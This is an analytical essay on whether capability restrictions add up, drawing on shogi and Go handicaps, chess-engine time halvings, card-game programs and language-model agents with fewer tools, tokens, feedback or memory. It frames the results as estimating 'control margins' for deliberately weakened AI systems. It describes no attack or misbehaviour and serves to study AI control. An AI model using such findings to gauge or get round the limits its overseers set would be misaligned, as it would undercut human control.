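In shogi, a player who captures a piece can later drop it back on the board as their own. The stronger player gives a handicap by removing pieces before the game, and neither player can drop those pieces. A material lead counts for less in shogi than in chess because exchanged pieces come back into play. A chess player who is ahead can exchange pieces until the opponent has almost nothing left, as titotal did against Stockfish.

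In shogi, each side starts with one rook and one bishop, the strongest pieces. It also has two lances, which start in the corners and move only straight forward, and two knights next to them, which jump only forward. The Japan Shogi Association matches handicaps to differences in amateur rank. An earlier system did the same with slightly different numbers.

| Stronger player starts without | Current gap in ranks | Earlier gap in ranks | Sum of the earlier single-piece gaps |
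|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the weaker player moves first | 1 | – | – |
| Left lance | 2 | 1 | – |
| Bishop | 3 | 2 | – |
| Rook | 4 | 3 | – |
| Rook and left lance | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rook and bishop ("two-piece") | 6–7 | 5 | 5 |
| Rook, bishop and left lance | – | 6 | 6 |
| Rook, bishop and both lances ("four-piece") | 8–9 | 7 | 7 |
| The same and the left knight ("five-piece") | – | 8 | – |
| Rook, bishop, both lances and both knights ("six-piece") | 10 or more | 9 | – |

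On the earlier ladder, the handicaps add up exactly. The rook is worth three ranks, the bishop two, and both together five. On the current ladder, the handicaps look subadditive. The rook and lance add up to six ranks but together count as five, and the pieces in the four-piece handicap add up to eleven but together count as eight or nine.

Most of that difference comes from where the handicap scale starts. The current system counts moving first as a whole rank, although it is a very slight advantage in professional games, and this raises every other handicap by one rank. Adding the rook and the bishop counts that extra rank twice. Without it, the rook is worth three ranks, the bishop two, and the pair five or six. In Go, the handicap names include an extra half-stone, which causes the same error. An evaluator who adds two losses likewise has to measure both from the same zero, or a loss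 common to every restricted set-up, such as that from unfamiliar instructions, will be counted twice.

The perfect sums of the earlier ladder are also somewhat suspect. It lists nine handicaps in order of size and numbers them 1 to 9, so the numbers may only be positions in the list. Several systems for matching handicaps to ranks are in use, and none is generally accepted. The numbers also don't apply to professionals, whose ranks are closer together in strength.

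### From four missing pieces to six

Experienced players disagree sharply with the official shogi ladder on large handicaps. The ladder puts six-piece one step above four-piece. Kaufman, who ran Leela's odds matches and wrote a guide to shogi handicaps, reports that Nada Rensho, a 9 dan professional and the leading authority on large handicaps, considered six-piece nearly twice as large as four-piece. Kaufman finds this only slightly exaggerated.

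On the earlier ladder, a four-piece handicap is worth seven ranks. Doubling that would put a six-piece handicap at 14, so the two knights would be worth up to seven ranks instead of two, more than the rook and bishop together.

This is probably because lances and knights are substitutes in guarding the edges of the board. With only the lances gone, the knights still offer some protection, but with both gone the edges are open to attack, so the losses are superadditive. Nada's judgement is still one expert's impression, and "twice as large" has no exact meaning without a scale.

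In practice, though, Kaufman observes that strong amateurs below dan level often lose to professionals even at a six-piece handicap. Many don't know the recommended openings and play a normal game, in which the open edges hardly matter. The game then resembles one at a two-piece handicap, which an amateur needs to be about 2 dan to win. Even those who have studied usually follow published openings that attack only one edge, which Kaufman regards as really five-piece openings.

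The handicap from the same six missing pieces can thus vary greatly with what the opponent has learned. An unprepared amateur who ignores the edges gains almost nothing from the absence of the stronger player's lances and knights, which make up four of the six. The combination is superadditive against an expert but close to subadditive against such an amateur.

The value of even a single knight depends on which side of the board it starts on. The five-piece handicap has two versions, and removing the left knight gives a significantly larger handicap than removing the right, because the weaker player's rook and bishop both point towards that side. Removing the left lance is also a larger handicap than removing the right one. A paired-comparison model with one covariate for knights and one for lances would average over these differences.

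Removing a piece can even help the side that loses it. In a variant called Taikō shogi, the weaker player moves first and starts without the pawn in front of the rook. This lets the rook cross the board on the first move, capture a pawn and promote to a stronger piece. Players consider this variant roughly equal to a two-piece handicap. In 2017, people looking for ways to challenge Ponanza, the champion shogi program, changed the variant by giving the missing pawn to the stronger side to drop later. With that pawn available to block the attack, the handicap shrinks to about the size of a missing bishop. On the earlier ladder the difference is three ranks, as much as a rook. These are rough judgements, but a pawn would normally be worth far less.

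Measuring the interactions properly would take many games on one scale, and published engine measurements of shogi handicaps seem to be rare. *Reinforcement Learning for Shogi Handicap Games* (Yamashita, 2021) describes the most relevant experiment. The program learned without human knowledge by playing itself 9.8 million times, both in even games and at six handicaps from lance to six-piece. At each handicap, the training procedure automatically weakened the side with all its pieces until both sides won about half the games. The trained program plays either side of all these handicaps at a high-dan level.

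The amount of weakening measures the handicap. The losses add up on that scale if the reduction in the program's strength needed to balance a two-piece handicap, where both the rook and the bishop are missing, equals the sum of the reductions needed for each piece alone. The program has also been trained to play with pieces missing, which Stockfish had not. However, a weakened program may make different mistakes from a human amateur, so the handicaps may not be the same size in human play.

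### What repeated play corrects

Go and shogi players can adjust a handicap between games. In classical ten-game Go matches, a player who won three or four games in a row usually forced a change in the handicap. The two players soon learned how much the stones helped in games between them, whatever their value in general. Players don't need a theory of how handicaps combine, because they test the combination directly.

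After each tournament, the European Go Federation's rating system adjusts players' ratings according to how their results differed from the prediction, but it leaves the value of a stone fixed. It includes handicap games partly to keep ratings in line with ranks. Suppose a stone was really worth only 80 rating points instead of 100. A player who always took five stones would receive 360 points of help where the old formula counted 450. They would lose more often than expected, and their rating would fall until it was 90 points too low. The predictions would then match their handicap games but not their even games. The system therefore creates part of the agreement between stones and ratings, so checking the value of a stone requires players who regularly play both kinds of game.

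Playing with a handicap also teaches the weaker player to exploit it, so a handicap that was fair last year may be too large now. According to an i-tsu-tsu article on learning shogi, the weaker player generally attacks where the stronger player's pieces are missing. As the handicap shrinks, this gets harder, and the learner has to bring up more pieces and build a defence.

What counts as fair can also depend on the purpose. *Handicap and equality in wagering shogi* (Matsumoto, 2024) compares the official handicaps with a set that gamblers developed in the late Showa period, which ended in 1989, and finds that the two reflect different ideas of equality.

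The most important limitation for estimating control margins is that both traditions calibrate the point at which each side wins half the time, whereas evaluators usually need to know whether a restricted system's chance of causing harm is very low. In the Go example with six stones as the fair handicap, the two conventions agree exactly on the fair game but give Black a 7.1% and a 9.5% chance of winning with two stones. The gap could easily be wider for a game less regular than Go. Players can also learn from a loss and play the same opponent again, but even one loss may be unacceptable for a developer.

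## Less thinking time and hidden information in games

Unlike the removal of a rook, a limit on computation can be tightened by degrees, so an evaluator can ask whether the effects of tightening a single restriction repeatedly add up. For example, if halving a system's thinking time lowers its rating by 20 Elo, the evaluator can ask whether halving it again would lower the rating by another 20.

Restrictions would add up if games worked like the following simple model. Two players each draw one random number per unit of computation, and whoever draws the highest number wins. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n / (n + m), so the odds are n to m. Halving a player's computation therefore always halves its odds of winning, which lowers its rating by 400 × log10(2) ≈ 120 Elo whatever the starting point.

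*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) mentions this model because programs trained to play the board game Hex behaved somewhat like it. Over a wide middle range, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo, or 150 per doubling. But when Jones varied how much a trained program searched before each move, its strength followed an S-shaped curve. Halving the search therefore reduces strength only slightly when the program starts near the flat top of the curve, but much more when it starts in the steep middle.

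### Eight halvings of Obscuro's thinking time

The cleanest measurements come from Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach and win by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands of them. On each move, it samples at most a few hundred of these positions, builds a tree of possible continuations and computes a nearly optimal strategy for both sides. It keeps extending the tree until time runs out.

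Zhang and Sandholm played eight matches of 10,000 games, each between two versions of Obscuro that differed only in thinking time.

| Seconds per move | Score of the slower version | Elo gained by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 16 |
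| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16 |

Halving Obscuro's thinking time four times from 16 seconds lowered its rating by about 75 Elo in total, and the next four halvings lowered it by about 165. The standard error of each match is only about 3 Elo, so chance cannot explain the difference. Draws became more common at longer times, which shrinks rating gaps, but this explains little of it. When only decisive games are counted, doubling the shortest time in the table still adds 49 Elo, while the doubling that reaches the longest time adds 19.

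Suppose an evaluator measures the Elo loss from one halving of thinking time and multiplies it by eight to predict how the 1/16-second version would do against the 16-second version. Starting from 16 seconds, the evaluator would predict a loss of 128 Elo and a score of 32%. Starting from 1/8 of a second, the evaluator would predict about 360 Elo and 11%. The losses measured in the eight matches add up to 240 Elo, or a score of 20%. Repeated halving is thus superadditive on the Elo scale when the evaluator starts from the full system, and extrapolating from there underestimates the margin, which is the safer error. Extrapolating upwards from tests at short times overstates the margin, and an evaluator with a small budget is likely to run those tests because they need less compute.

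An estimate of the Elo lost per halving of thinking time should therefore state the starting time. Obscuro loses 16 Elo per halving above two seconds, but nearly three times as much below half a second. "75 Elo for a cut from 16 seconds to one" is usable because it gives both times. The gain per doubling also doesn't decline smoothly. It is flat over the three shortest times and again over the three longest, so the table doesn't show when further thinking time would stop helping.

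The total of 240 Elo also assumes that gaps add up along a chain of opponents, because Zhang and Sandholm did not match the fastest version directly against the slowest. *Time odds matches*, from rebel13.nl, reports such direct matches for two ordinary chess engines. For Stockfish 14, the gaps from four successive doublings, starting at one second a move, add up to 112 Elo, while a direct match between one and 16 seconds gives 121. For Komodo Dragon 2.5, the figures are 154 and 185. Each 16-second version played only 1,000 games across all its opponents, so the differences may be noise.

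### The same halvings with the whole board visible

Ordinary chess engines also gain less from each doubling as their time increases. Andreas Strangmüller played 3,000 games at each of eight doublings with the engine Komodo 9.3, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The results, which cover as many doublings as Obscuro's, are in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, with posts by duncan and Laskos.

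| | First four halvings from the longest time | Next four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscuro, Fog of War chess | 75 | 165 | 240 |
| Komodo 9.3, ordinary chess | 276 | 490 | 766 |

Komodo lost three times as much as Obscuro overall, but in both programs the later halvings cost about twice as much as the earlier ones. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found an even steeper decline in a small chess network trained from scratch. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches a move added 469 Elo, the next tenfold increase added 189 and the one after that 137. (Braun ran more searches in parallel at the two highest settings, which can weaken play, so the true decline may be gentler.)

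There is only weak evidence that thinking time is worth less when the board is hidden, because the programs compared differ in far more than how much of the board is visible to them. Over the four doublings from one to 16 seconds, the engines tested by rebel13.nl gained between 112 Elo (Stockfish 14) and 471 (Fruit 2.1), a fourfold spread even though all of them play with the whole board visible. Obscuro gained 75 over the same times, which is less than any of them but not far below Stockfish.

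Even the comparison with Stockfish depends on how draws are counted. With two seconds a move against an opponent's one, Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games but won about five-sixths of the rest. Obscuro drew 16% and won 54% of the rest. So the extra second helped Stockfish far more in decisive games, but draws hid most of this advantage. In Fog of War chess, luck also reduces the advantage of the stronger player. Zhang and Sandholm note that even a perfect player would sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random, since no one can guard against every attack from squares they cannot see. Luck therefore limits how far apart two players' ratings can be, and so how much any amount of computation can raise a rating.

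A figure from the history of chess programs is even less suitable for estimating a margin, because it compares different programs, and the later ones also had better software. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo, or 73 per doubling. In contrast, Stockfish 14 loses only 24 Elo when its time is halved from 16 seconds to eight. Laskos, who had often made general statements about the gain per doubling, later withdrew them because he decided that the gain depends too much on the openings, the opponents and the treatment of draws for any general figure to make sense.

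### Switching off parts of Obscuro

Zhang and Sandholm also removed four of Obscuro's improvements, first one at a time and then all together. They did not add up the individual losses, but readers can do so from their results.

Obscuro lost 149 Elo without its limit on how randomly it chooses among good moves, and 56 without the ability to revise certain parts of its earlier plans. Two smaller changes, to how it extends its tree and how it weights the sampled positions, each lowered its rating by 23. These losses sum to 251 Elo. Zhang and Sandholm tested all four removals at once by playing the full and stripped versions against the previous best program. The full version scored 85.1% and the stripped version 72.6%, a loss of 133 Elo, which is slightly less than the loss from the first removal alone. Adding the separate losses would have predicted a score of 57% for the stripped version.

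Each single removal was tested against the full Obscuro, but the combined removal was tested against an older program, so the Elo losses may not be directly comparable. Another result suggests that ratings carry over fairly well between these opponents. Obscuro with a crude method of judging positions was 262 Elo weaker than the full version and 35 stronger than the older program. This implies that the full version is 297 Elo stronger than the older program, close to the 303 measured in their direct match. One such agreement doesn't guarantee that the other removals would lower Elo by the same amount against both opponents, but the 118-Elo shortfall is large, so the restrictions were probably subadditive.

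### Hiding the cards and cutting the search

Finding out how information and computation interact requires varying both in the same program against the same opponent. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) did this with the card game Gin Rummy in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*. Each player holds ten cards and tries to arrange them into runs and sets without seeing the opponent's hand or the order of the deck.

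The program chooses a move by simulating continuations of the game, called rollouts. One version searches from the true state of the game, including the hidden cards. The other deals the unseen cards at random before each rollout. Both versions played against a fixed, rule-based expert.

| Rollouts per move | Win rate, cards hidden | Win rate, cards visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% (−382 Elo) | 41% (−63 Elo) |
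| 120 | 26% (−182 Elo) | 85% (+301 Elo) |

Hiding the cards from the strongest version lowers its rating by 483 Elo, and cutting its search to 10 rollouts lowers it by 364. Both restrictions together lower it by 683, so they are subadditive by about 165 Elo. If the losses added up, its win rate would be 4%, but the actual rate is 10%. The restrictions are also subadditive in percentage points, since the win rate falls by 59 points with the cards hidden, 44 with the search cut, and 75 with both.

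The extra rollouts add 364 Elo to a program that sees the cards and 200 to one that does not, so information and computation are complements here. If each setting got 400 games, the lower end of what Kelidari and colleagues used for their broad comparisons, this 164 Elo difference has a standard error of about 46 Elo and is unlikely to be chance.

Some of this comes from a flaw in the search. When the program deals the unseen cards at random, it plans separately for each deal, as though the real one would later be revealed. It might keep two options open because one wins if the opponent holds the king and the other wins if not, and then have no way to tell which to choose. Specialists call this error strategy fusion. Showing the program the cards both supplies the information and removes the error, so Kelidari and colleagues treat the gap between the two versions as an upper bound on the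 value of the information. A better search might also gain more from extra rollouts while the cards are hidden, which would shrink the interaction.

Programs that handle hidden information by sampling can even stop improving. *Student of Games* (2021) tested its own program against PimBot, a strong program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive. PimBot did no better with ten million simulations per search than with one million. An evaluator who cut its computation by nine-tenths would have gained no margin at all. (Leela's standard search without a queen went further and got worse.)

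### Buying back information with computation

*Traditional Wisdom and Monte Carlo Tree Search Face-to-Face* (2018) gives a rough idea of how much extra computation a system needs to make up for information it lacks. It tested programs on Scopone, an Italian card game for two teams. One team saw every hand and searched 1,000 iterations per move. The other saw only its own cards and searched first 4,000 iterations per move, then 32,000. The eightfold increase raised its wins from 5.5% to 13.2%. Counting ties as half a win, its deficit shrank from 373 Elo to 266. About 80 Elo of either figure comes from the seating, because the team that plays first is at a disadvantage even when both teams see everything. Closing the remaining gap of about 185 Elo would take about five more doublings of the search at the same rate, and probably more if returns diminish as they did for Obscuro. At 32,000 iterations,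 the program already needed 20 seconds on average to choose a card.

The effect of hiding information varies a great deal from game to game and even within one game. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested players with and without sight of the hidden cards in Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese card game, using 5,000 deals and the same amount of search. The player that saw the cards won 56.5% of the time and the other 43.6%, a gap of 90 Elo. But seeing the cards made a clear difference in only 1,421 of the deals. If those deals account for the whole gap, seeing the cards raised the win rate by about 45 percentage points in them and not at all in the rest. Cowling and colleagues did not vary the computation of the card-seeing player in this game, so their result does not show how the effect of hidden information depends on the amount of search. It does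 show that an average loss can come from a minority of tasks in which withholding information matters greatly, while withholding it offers no protection in the majority.

The value of information depends on what a system can do with it. Kelidari and colleagues also trained a small neural network that plays Gin Rummy without any search. When they retrained it with the opponent's hand as an extra input, it won 24.7% of its games against the expert, compared with 25.5% without. They did not check whether the network had learned to use the extra input. In mahjong, by contrast, *Suphx* (2020) describes a trained player with access to the hidden tiles as far stronger than a normal one. An evaluator who tested withholding information only on the small Gin Rummy network would have seen no benefit from the restriction, even though it lowers a searching program's rating by hundreds of Elo.

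A very capable system may be able to work out what a developer withholds. In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models competed against opponents over five rounds, either with or without being given the opponents' strategies in advance. The information kept helping weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2, which barely improved from round to round without it. GPT-5 gained very little from the information, but it already won often without it, so its win rate had little room to rise. Harder opponents might have shown a larger benefit.

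## Language-model agents with fewer resources

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again, until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. A developer can limit the agent's computation by capping the tokens (fragments of words) it reads and writes, the steps it takes or the answers it submits. The developer can limit its tools by removing a search engine or the ability to run code, and its memory by shortening the context window (the text it can take into account at once) or restricting the notes it keeps. The developer can also limit its information by withholding documents about the task or feedback on whether an answer was right.

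These limits overlap more than they do in board games. A search tool also supplies information, and every search result uses tokens and takes up space in the context window. Removing one resource can therefore weaken another or free up more of it.

Few studies limit two or more of these resources together and report every combination. Most researchers remove one component at a time from a complete agent, which can't reveal an interaction. The results from those few studies include superadditive, subadditive and crossover interactions. Task success rates convert to Elo points in the usual way, with 0 for a 50% chance of success, although the agent has no opponent and so no real rating.

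### Two tools that do the same job

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) has one of the clearest tables. The paper tested an agent that translated 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and had to state each theorem correctly but not prove it. A translation counted as a success if Lean accepted it and two language models judged that it meant the same as the original. A human expert reviewed 138 of these successes and disagreed with three.

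The agent could have up to three tools. Compiler feedback let it run its code and read the error messages. A search tool let it look up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library, or search the web. A drafting tool let it get a first translation from a smaller model trained specially on Lean.

| Other tools available | Without drafting tool | With drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler feedback and search | 62.0% (+85 Elo) | 60.5% (+74 Elo) |
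| Compiler feedback only | 61.3% (+80 Elo) | 58.8% (+61 Elo) |
| Search only | 33.0% (−123 Elo) | 36.0% (−100 Elo) |
| Neither | 19.8% (−244 Elo) | 24.5% (−196 Elo) |

The agent with all three tools loses 13 Elo when search is removed and 174 when compiler feedback is removed, a total of 187. It loses 270 when both are removed, so the two restrictions are superadditive by 83 Elo. In percentage points, the separate losses are 1.75 and 24.5, and the combined loss is 36, almost 10 points more than their sum.

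Without the drafting tool, the interaction is larger, at 115 Elo or 12.5 percentage points. But for the case with no tools at all, the researchers used results from a single prompt, which they considered equivalent to an agent with no tools. Removing the last tool therefore also removed the agent's chance to revise its work, which could explain some of the extra loss. The 83 Elo figure avoids this problem. Its standard error is about 37 if the four results are independent, so it is probably not due to chance.

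Search and compiler feedback are substitutes because both draw on the same copy of Lean. An agent that invents a name for a theorem can find its mistake by looking the name up or by reading the compiler's error message. The agent used the compiler less when it also had search, with 30% fewer runs when it lacked the drafting tool. An evaluator who removed search alone would see almost no effect, though search adds 11 to 13 percentage points for an agent without compiler feedback.

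The drafting tool's effect may reverse when the agent has compiler feedback. Removing the tool lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 points without compiler feedback but raised it by 1.5 to 2.5 points with feedback. The rise is small enough to be chance, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that a draft can anchor the agent to a poor formulation that it would otherwise have improved.

The evidence for a crossover is firmer if success means only that Lean accepts the code, regardless of its content. Removing search from agents without compiler feedback lowered the acceptance rate by about 20 points. Removing search from agents with compiler feedback raised it by about 4 points, both with and without the drafting tool. One possible reason is the agent's limit of 24 steps. In the set-ups without the drafting tool, an agent with both search and feedback made about seven tool calls per theorem, compared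 with four for an agent with feedback alone, so it may have run out of steps more often. Whether the same two restrictions show a crossover can therefore depend on how success is measured.

The losses also depend on the subject. Averaged over the other tools, removing compiler feedback lowered success from 81% to 28% in complex analysis, a loss of 416 Elo, but only from 57% to 38% in topology, a loss of 134. The losses depend less on the model. Going from all three tools to a single prompt lowered GPT-5.2's rating by 318 Elo, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 271 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 276. The researchers tested the other combinations only on GPT-5.2, and more recent models may have learned Lean's library well enough to need less help.

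### Feedback needs a second attempt

Being told that an answer is wrong helps only if the agent may answer again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026. One test used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, and gave the models no tools. Each model tried each question five times with feedback on every submitted answer and five times without. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model didn't know which one.

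The researchers report how much repeated attempts raised the success rate, and the rates themselves can be calculated from these gains. With feedback, for example, further attempts added 25.2 percentage points and multiplied the success rate by 2.03, so the rate after the first attempt must have been about 24.5%.

| Computation allowed | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens, many attempts | 50% (−2 Elo) | 33% (−122 Elo) |
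| 64,000 tokens, many attempts | 34% (−114 Elo) | 25% (−193 Elo) |
| One attempt | 24% (−196 Elo) | 24% (−202 Elo) |

Relative to the top left of the table, limiting the agent to one attempt lowers its Elo by 193, and withholding feedback lowers it by 120. Both restrictions together lower it by only 200, which is 113 less than the sum. The success rate falls by 26 percentage points, compared with 42 if the separate losses are added. An evaluator who added the Elo losses would expect the agent to succeed 14% of the time under both restrictions, but it succeeds 24% of the time. The losses overlap because of the test's rules, since feedback comes too late to affect a single attempt.

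The token limit interacts less strongly with feedback. Cutting the budget from 5 million tokens to 64,000 lowers the agent's rating by 112 Elo, withholding feedback lowers it by 120, and doing both lowers it by 191, so the restrictions are subadditive by about 41 Elo, or 7 percentage points. An agent with 64,000 tokens can still make several attempts, so feedback is still of some use to it.

Without feedback, the models rarely used up their token budget. In 98% of those runs, the test stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer. A larger budget can't help when a model repeats a wrong answer and gets no signal that it is wrong. Feedback provided that signal, which showed that the model had to try something else.

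On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 15.9 points more with feedback than without. The difference was much smaller on the study's other four tests: 4 points on tasks in a computer terminal, 3.3 on software engineering, 3 on medical questions and 2.2 on research-level mathematics (with only 12 problems). On all but the medical questions, the agent could check some of its work by running code, which may substitute for feedback. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the UK's AI Security Institute, where most of the study's researchers work, also found that extra computation helps most where agents can verify their own work. The medical questions don't fit this explanation, because the models had no tools there and feedback still added little. A better test would be to remove the code tools from the other three tests and compare results with and without feedback.

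For many harmful tasks, a developer can't withhold feedback. An agent that tries a password, for example, learns at once whether it works. The losses in the right-hand column wouldn't apply for these tasks, and the evaluator should start from the left-hand column.

### One long run or ten short ones

A developer could also cap the length of each run without capping the number of runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total token budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On the terminal tasks, the ten short runs did worse than the long run until the total budget reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, and then did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, they began to do better at about 219,000 tokens.

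Splitting the computation into ten runs weakens the agent when the total is small and strengthens it when the total is large (a crossover interaction). A short run can't solve a task that needs more steps than the run allows. Once each run is long enough, the agent has ten chances to avoid an early mistake. At the largest budget, ten runs solved 61% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions and one run solved 42%, averaged over the two feedback conditions. On software engineering, the figures were 70% and 67%.

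The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the time human experts needed for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve them, and found that tasks that took the experts longer also required more tokens. A token cap can therefore leave short tasks unaffected and make long ones impossible, so the average loss across both is a poor estimate of the loss on either.

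The right scale for adding up such losses is also uncertain. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The losses from repeatedly halving the budget would then add up in percentage points but not in Elo. If each doubling adds 10 points, a rise from 50% to 60% equals 70 Elo and a rise from 80% to 90% equals 141. This pattern has to end before the success rate reaches 0% or 100%.

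### Thirty-two versions of one agent

The largest full table is in *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested every combination of five agent components on 100 questions that required combining facts from several sources. The components were tool use and four added instructions, which told the model to plan, keep track of what it had found, reason in a fixed format and reflect after each step. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. It is not a success rate, so it has no exact Elo equivalent.

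For the model Llama 3.1 8B, an additive formula with one term per component explains 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. It also predicts scores left out of the fit better than a formula with interactions between pairs of components. Liu concludes that the effect of a combination can be predicted from the separate effects of its components.

The additive formula's good overall fit is weak evidence that the smaller restrictions add up, because tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation. The average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without, partly because the tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without tools could hardly score at all. Among the 16 versions with tools, the formula explains only 37% of the variation.

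The remaining 63% could be due to interactions or noise. Liu repeated some of the tests, including all four combinations of the reasoning and reflection instructions in an agent with tools, ten times with different random seeds.

| Added instructions | First run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Reasoning only | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Reflection only | 0.212 | 0.193 |
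| Neither | 0.284 | 0.233 |

In the first run, the agent with both instructions scored more than 0.05 lower when either one was removed, but slightly higher when both were removed. Over ten runs, the pattern is the same but much weaker. Removing one instruction lowers the score by 0.005 or 0.027, depending on which is removed, and removing both raises it by 0.013. The interaction is 0.045, or about two standard errors, so the crossover may be real, but the first run's estimate of 0.126 was almost three times as large.

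The effect of the memory instruction was even less stable. Adding it to an agent with tools lowered the score by 0.104 in the first run but by only 0.006 on average over ten runs. The same instruction slightly raised the score of an agent without tools, so an evaluator with only the first run would have found a large interaction between tools and memory.

Removing an instruction sometimes made the agent much stronger. With all five components, Llama 3.1 8B solved 24% of school mathematics problems. Without the planning instruction it solved 42%, a gain of 144 Elo, although this comes from a single run on 100 problems. Unhelpful instructions seem to lower the scores of larger models less. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with all five components.

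These results are more about how to prompt an agent than about what resources it has. The memory component, for instance, was a short instruction to keep track of facts, and it did not change the size of the model's context window. Removing that instruction restricts an agent much less than taking away its stored notes.

### More data, better tools or a better method

Computation and tools can also replace each other. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated system of variables and a budget for collecting data about it. The agents had to identify which variables directly affect a given outcome. They could collect observations, which used little of the budget, or run experiments, which used more.

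Without extra tools, the agent found exactly the right variables 17% of the time on the smallest budget and 78% of the time on a budget 125 times as large. Four basic statistical tools raised its success above 78% even on the smallest budget, because they let it find the answer from observations instead of experiments, which use more of the budget. A second set of tools, for checking causal conclusions, made hardly any difference on either budget.

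The larger budget and the statistical tools behave as substitutes. The restrictions are superadditive in percentage points, whatever the success rate of an agent that has both resources. If that agent always succeeded, removing either resource alone would lower its success rate by at most 22 points, while removing both would lower it by 83, at least 39 points more than the two separate drops combined. This difference would be larger if the agent succeeded less often.

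In Elo, the restrictions are superadditive if the agent with both resources succeeds less than about 98% of the time, but at higher success rates they could be additive or subadditive. Distinguishing a 98% success rate from 99.5% takes hundreds of runs, so a test on which that agent nearly always succeeds is poorly suited to detecting an interaction in Elo.

In this study, capping the amount of data that the agent could buy in a single request raised its success rate from 21% to 64%, a gain of 330 Elo. The agent chose sample sizes badly on its own, and the cap in effect set a good size for it. The cap also interacted with the wording of the prompt. Three prompts gave widely different results without the cap but indistinguishable results with it. A developer who imposed such a cap for safety would have made the agent stronger and good prompting unnecessary.

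A better method can also change how much a restriction lowers performance. In a harder version of the task, Liu and colleagues compared their agents with a scripted statistical procedure on the same problems.

| Budget | Agents | Scripted procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 9.7% (−388 Elo) | 82.0% (+263 Elo) |
| 5× | 37.5% (−89 Elo) | 94.0% (+478 Elo) |
| 25× | 67.3% (+125 Elo) | 96.7% (+587 Elo) |
| 125× | 72.9% (+172 Elo) | 96.7% (+587 Elo) |

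Cutting the budget from 125× to 1× lowers the agents' rating by 560 Elo but the scripted procedure's by only 323. The procedure also does better with the smallest budget than the agents do with the largest. A margin based on scarce data would disappear if an agent learned to follow the procedure.

In Joshi's tests of Leela without a queen, cutting computation weakened Leela more when it used the better search method. Here, the better method makes the agent depend less on its budget. An evaluator who knows only that an agent's methods will improve therefore can't tell whether a given restriction will become more or less effective.

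Agents that search the web show both patterns. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a model with an improved search method and 5 tool calls scored 0.338 on questions that take several steps to answer, while the same model with a standard method and 20 calls scored 0.334. The better method made up for the loss of three-quarters of the tool calls. But *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that a larger allowance of tool calls did not help search agents until a program kept them updated on how much was left. In that case, the extra calls and the information about them are complements.

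Telling an agent about its budget adds a sentence to its prompt, and any added sentence could change its behaviour. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment on coding agents that separately varies whether a limit is enforced and whether the agent is told about it. Some agents get a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the message about the limit, as a placebo. Tests of other restrictions could take the same precaution, since removing a tool usually also means removing its description from the prompt.

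### Memory, notes and context

A simple program shows exactly how memory can interact with another resource. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) describes tasks with eight operations. For each operation, the program must recall a stored number and pick the matching option from a list of up to eight. A program that remembers every number and checks every option always succeeds.

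Suppose there are eight options and the program may check only four before it has to guess. It finds the right one half the time and otherwise guesses correctly one time in four, so it succeeds 62.5% of the time. If instead it no longer has the number, it can only guess among all eight and succeeds 12.5% of the time. With both restrictions, it still succeeds 12.5% of the time, because checking options doesn't help it find the right one without the number. Compared with a 100% success rate without restrictions, the separate losses are 37.5 and 87.5 percentage points, but the combined loss is only 87.5.

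Because one mistake ends the task, a small loss in accuracy at each step becomes a large loss overall. A program with a 62.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right completes the task only 2.3% of the time. But the loss from limited memory depends on what the program stores. Some programs stored only the remainders they needed or worked out a plan in advance, and they solved tasks that programs storing the original numbers in limited memory could not.

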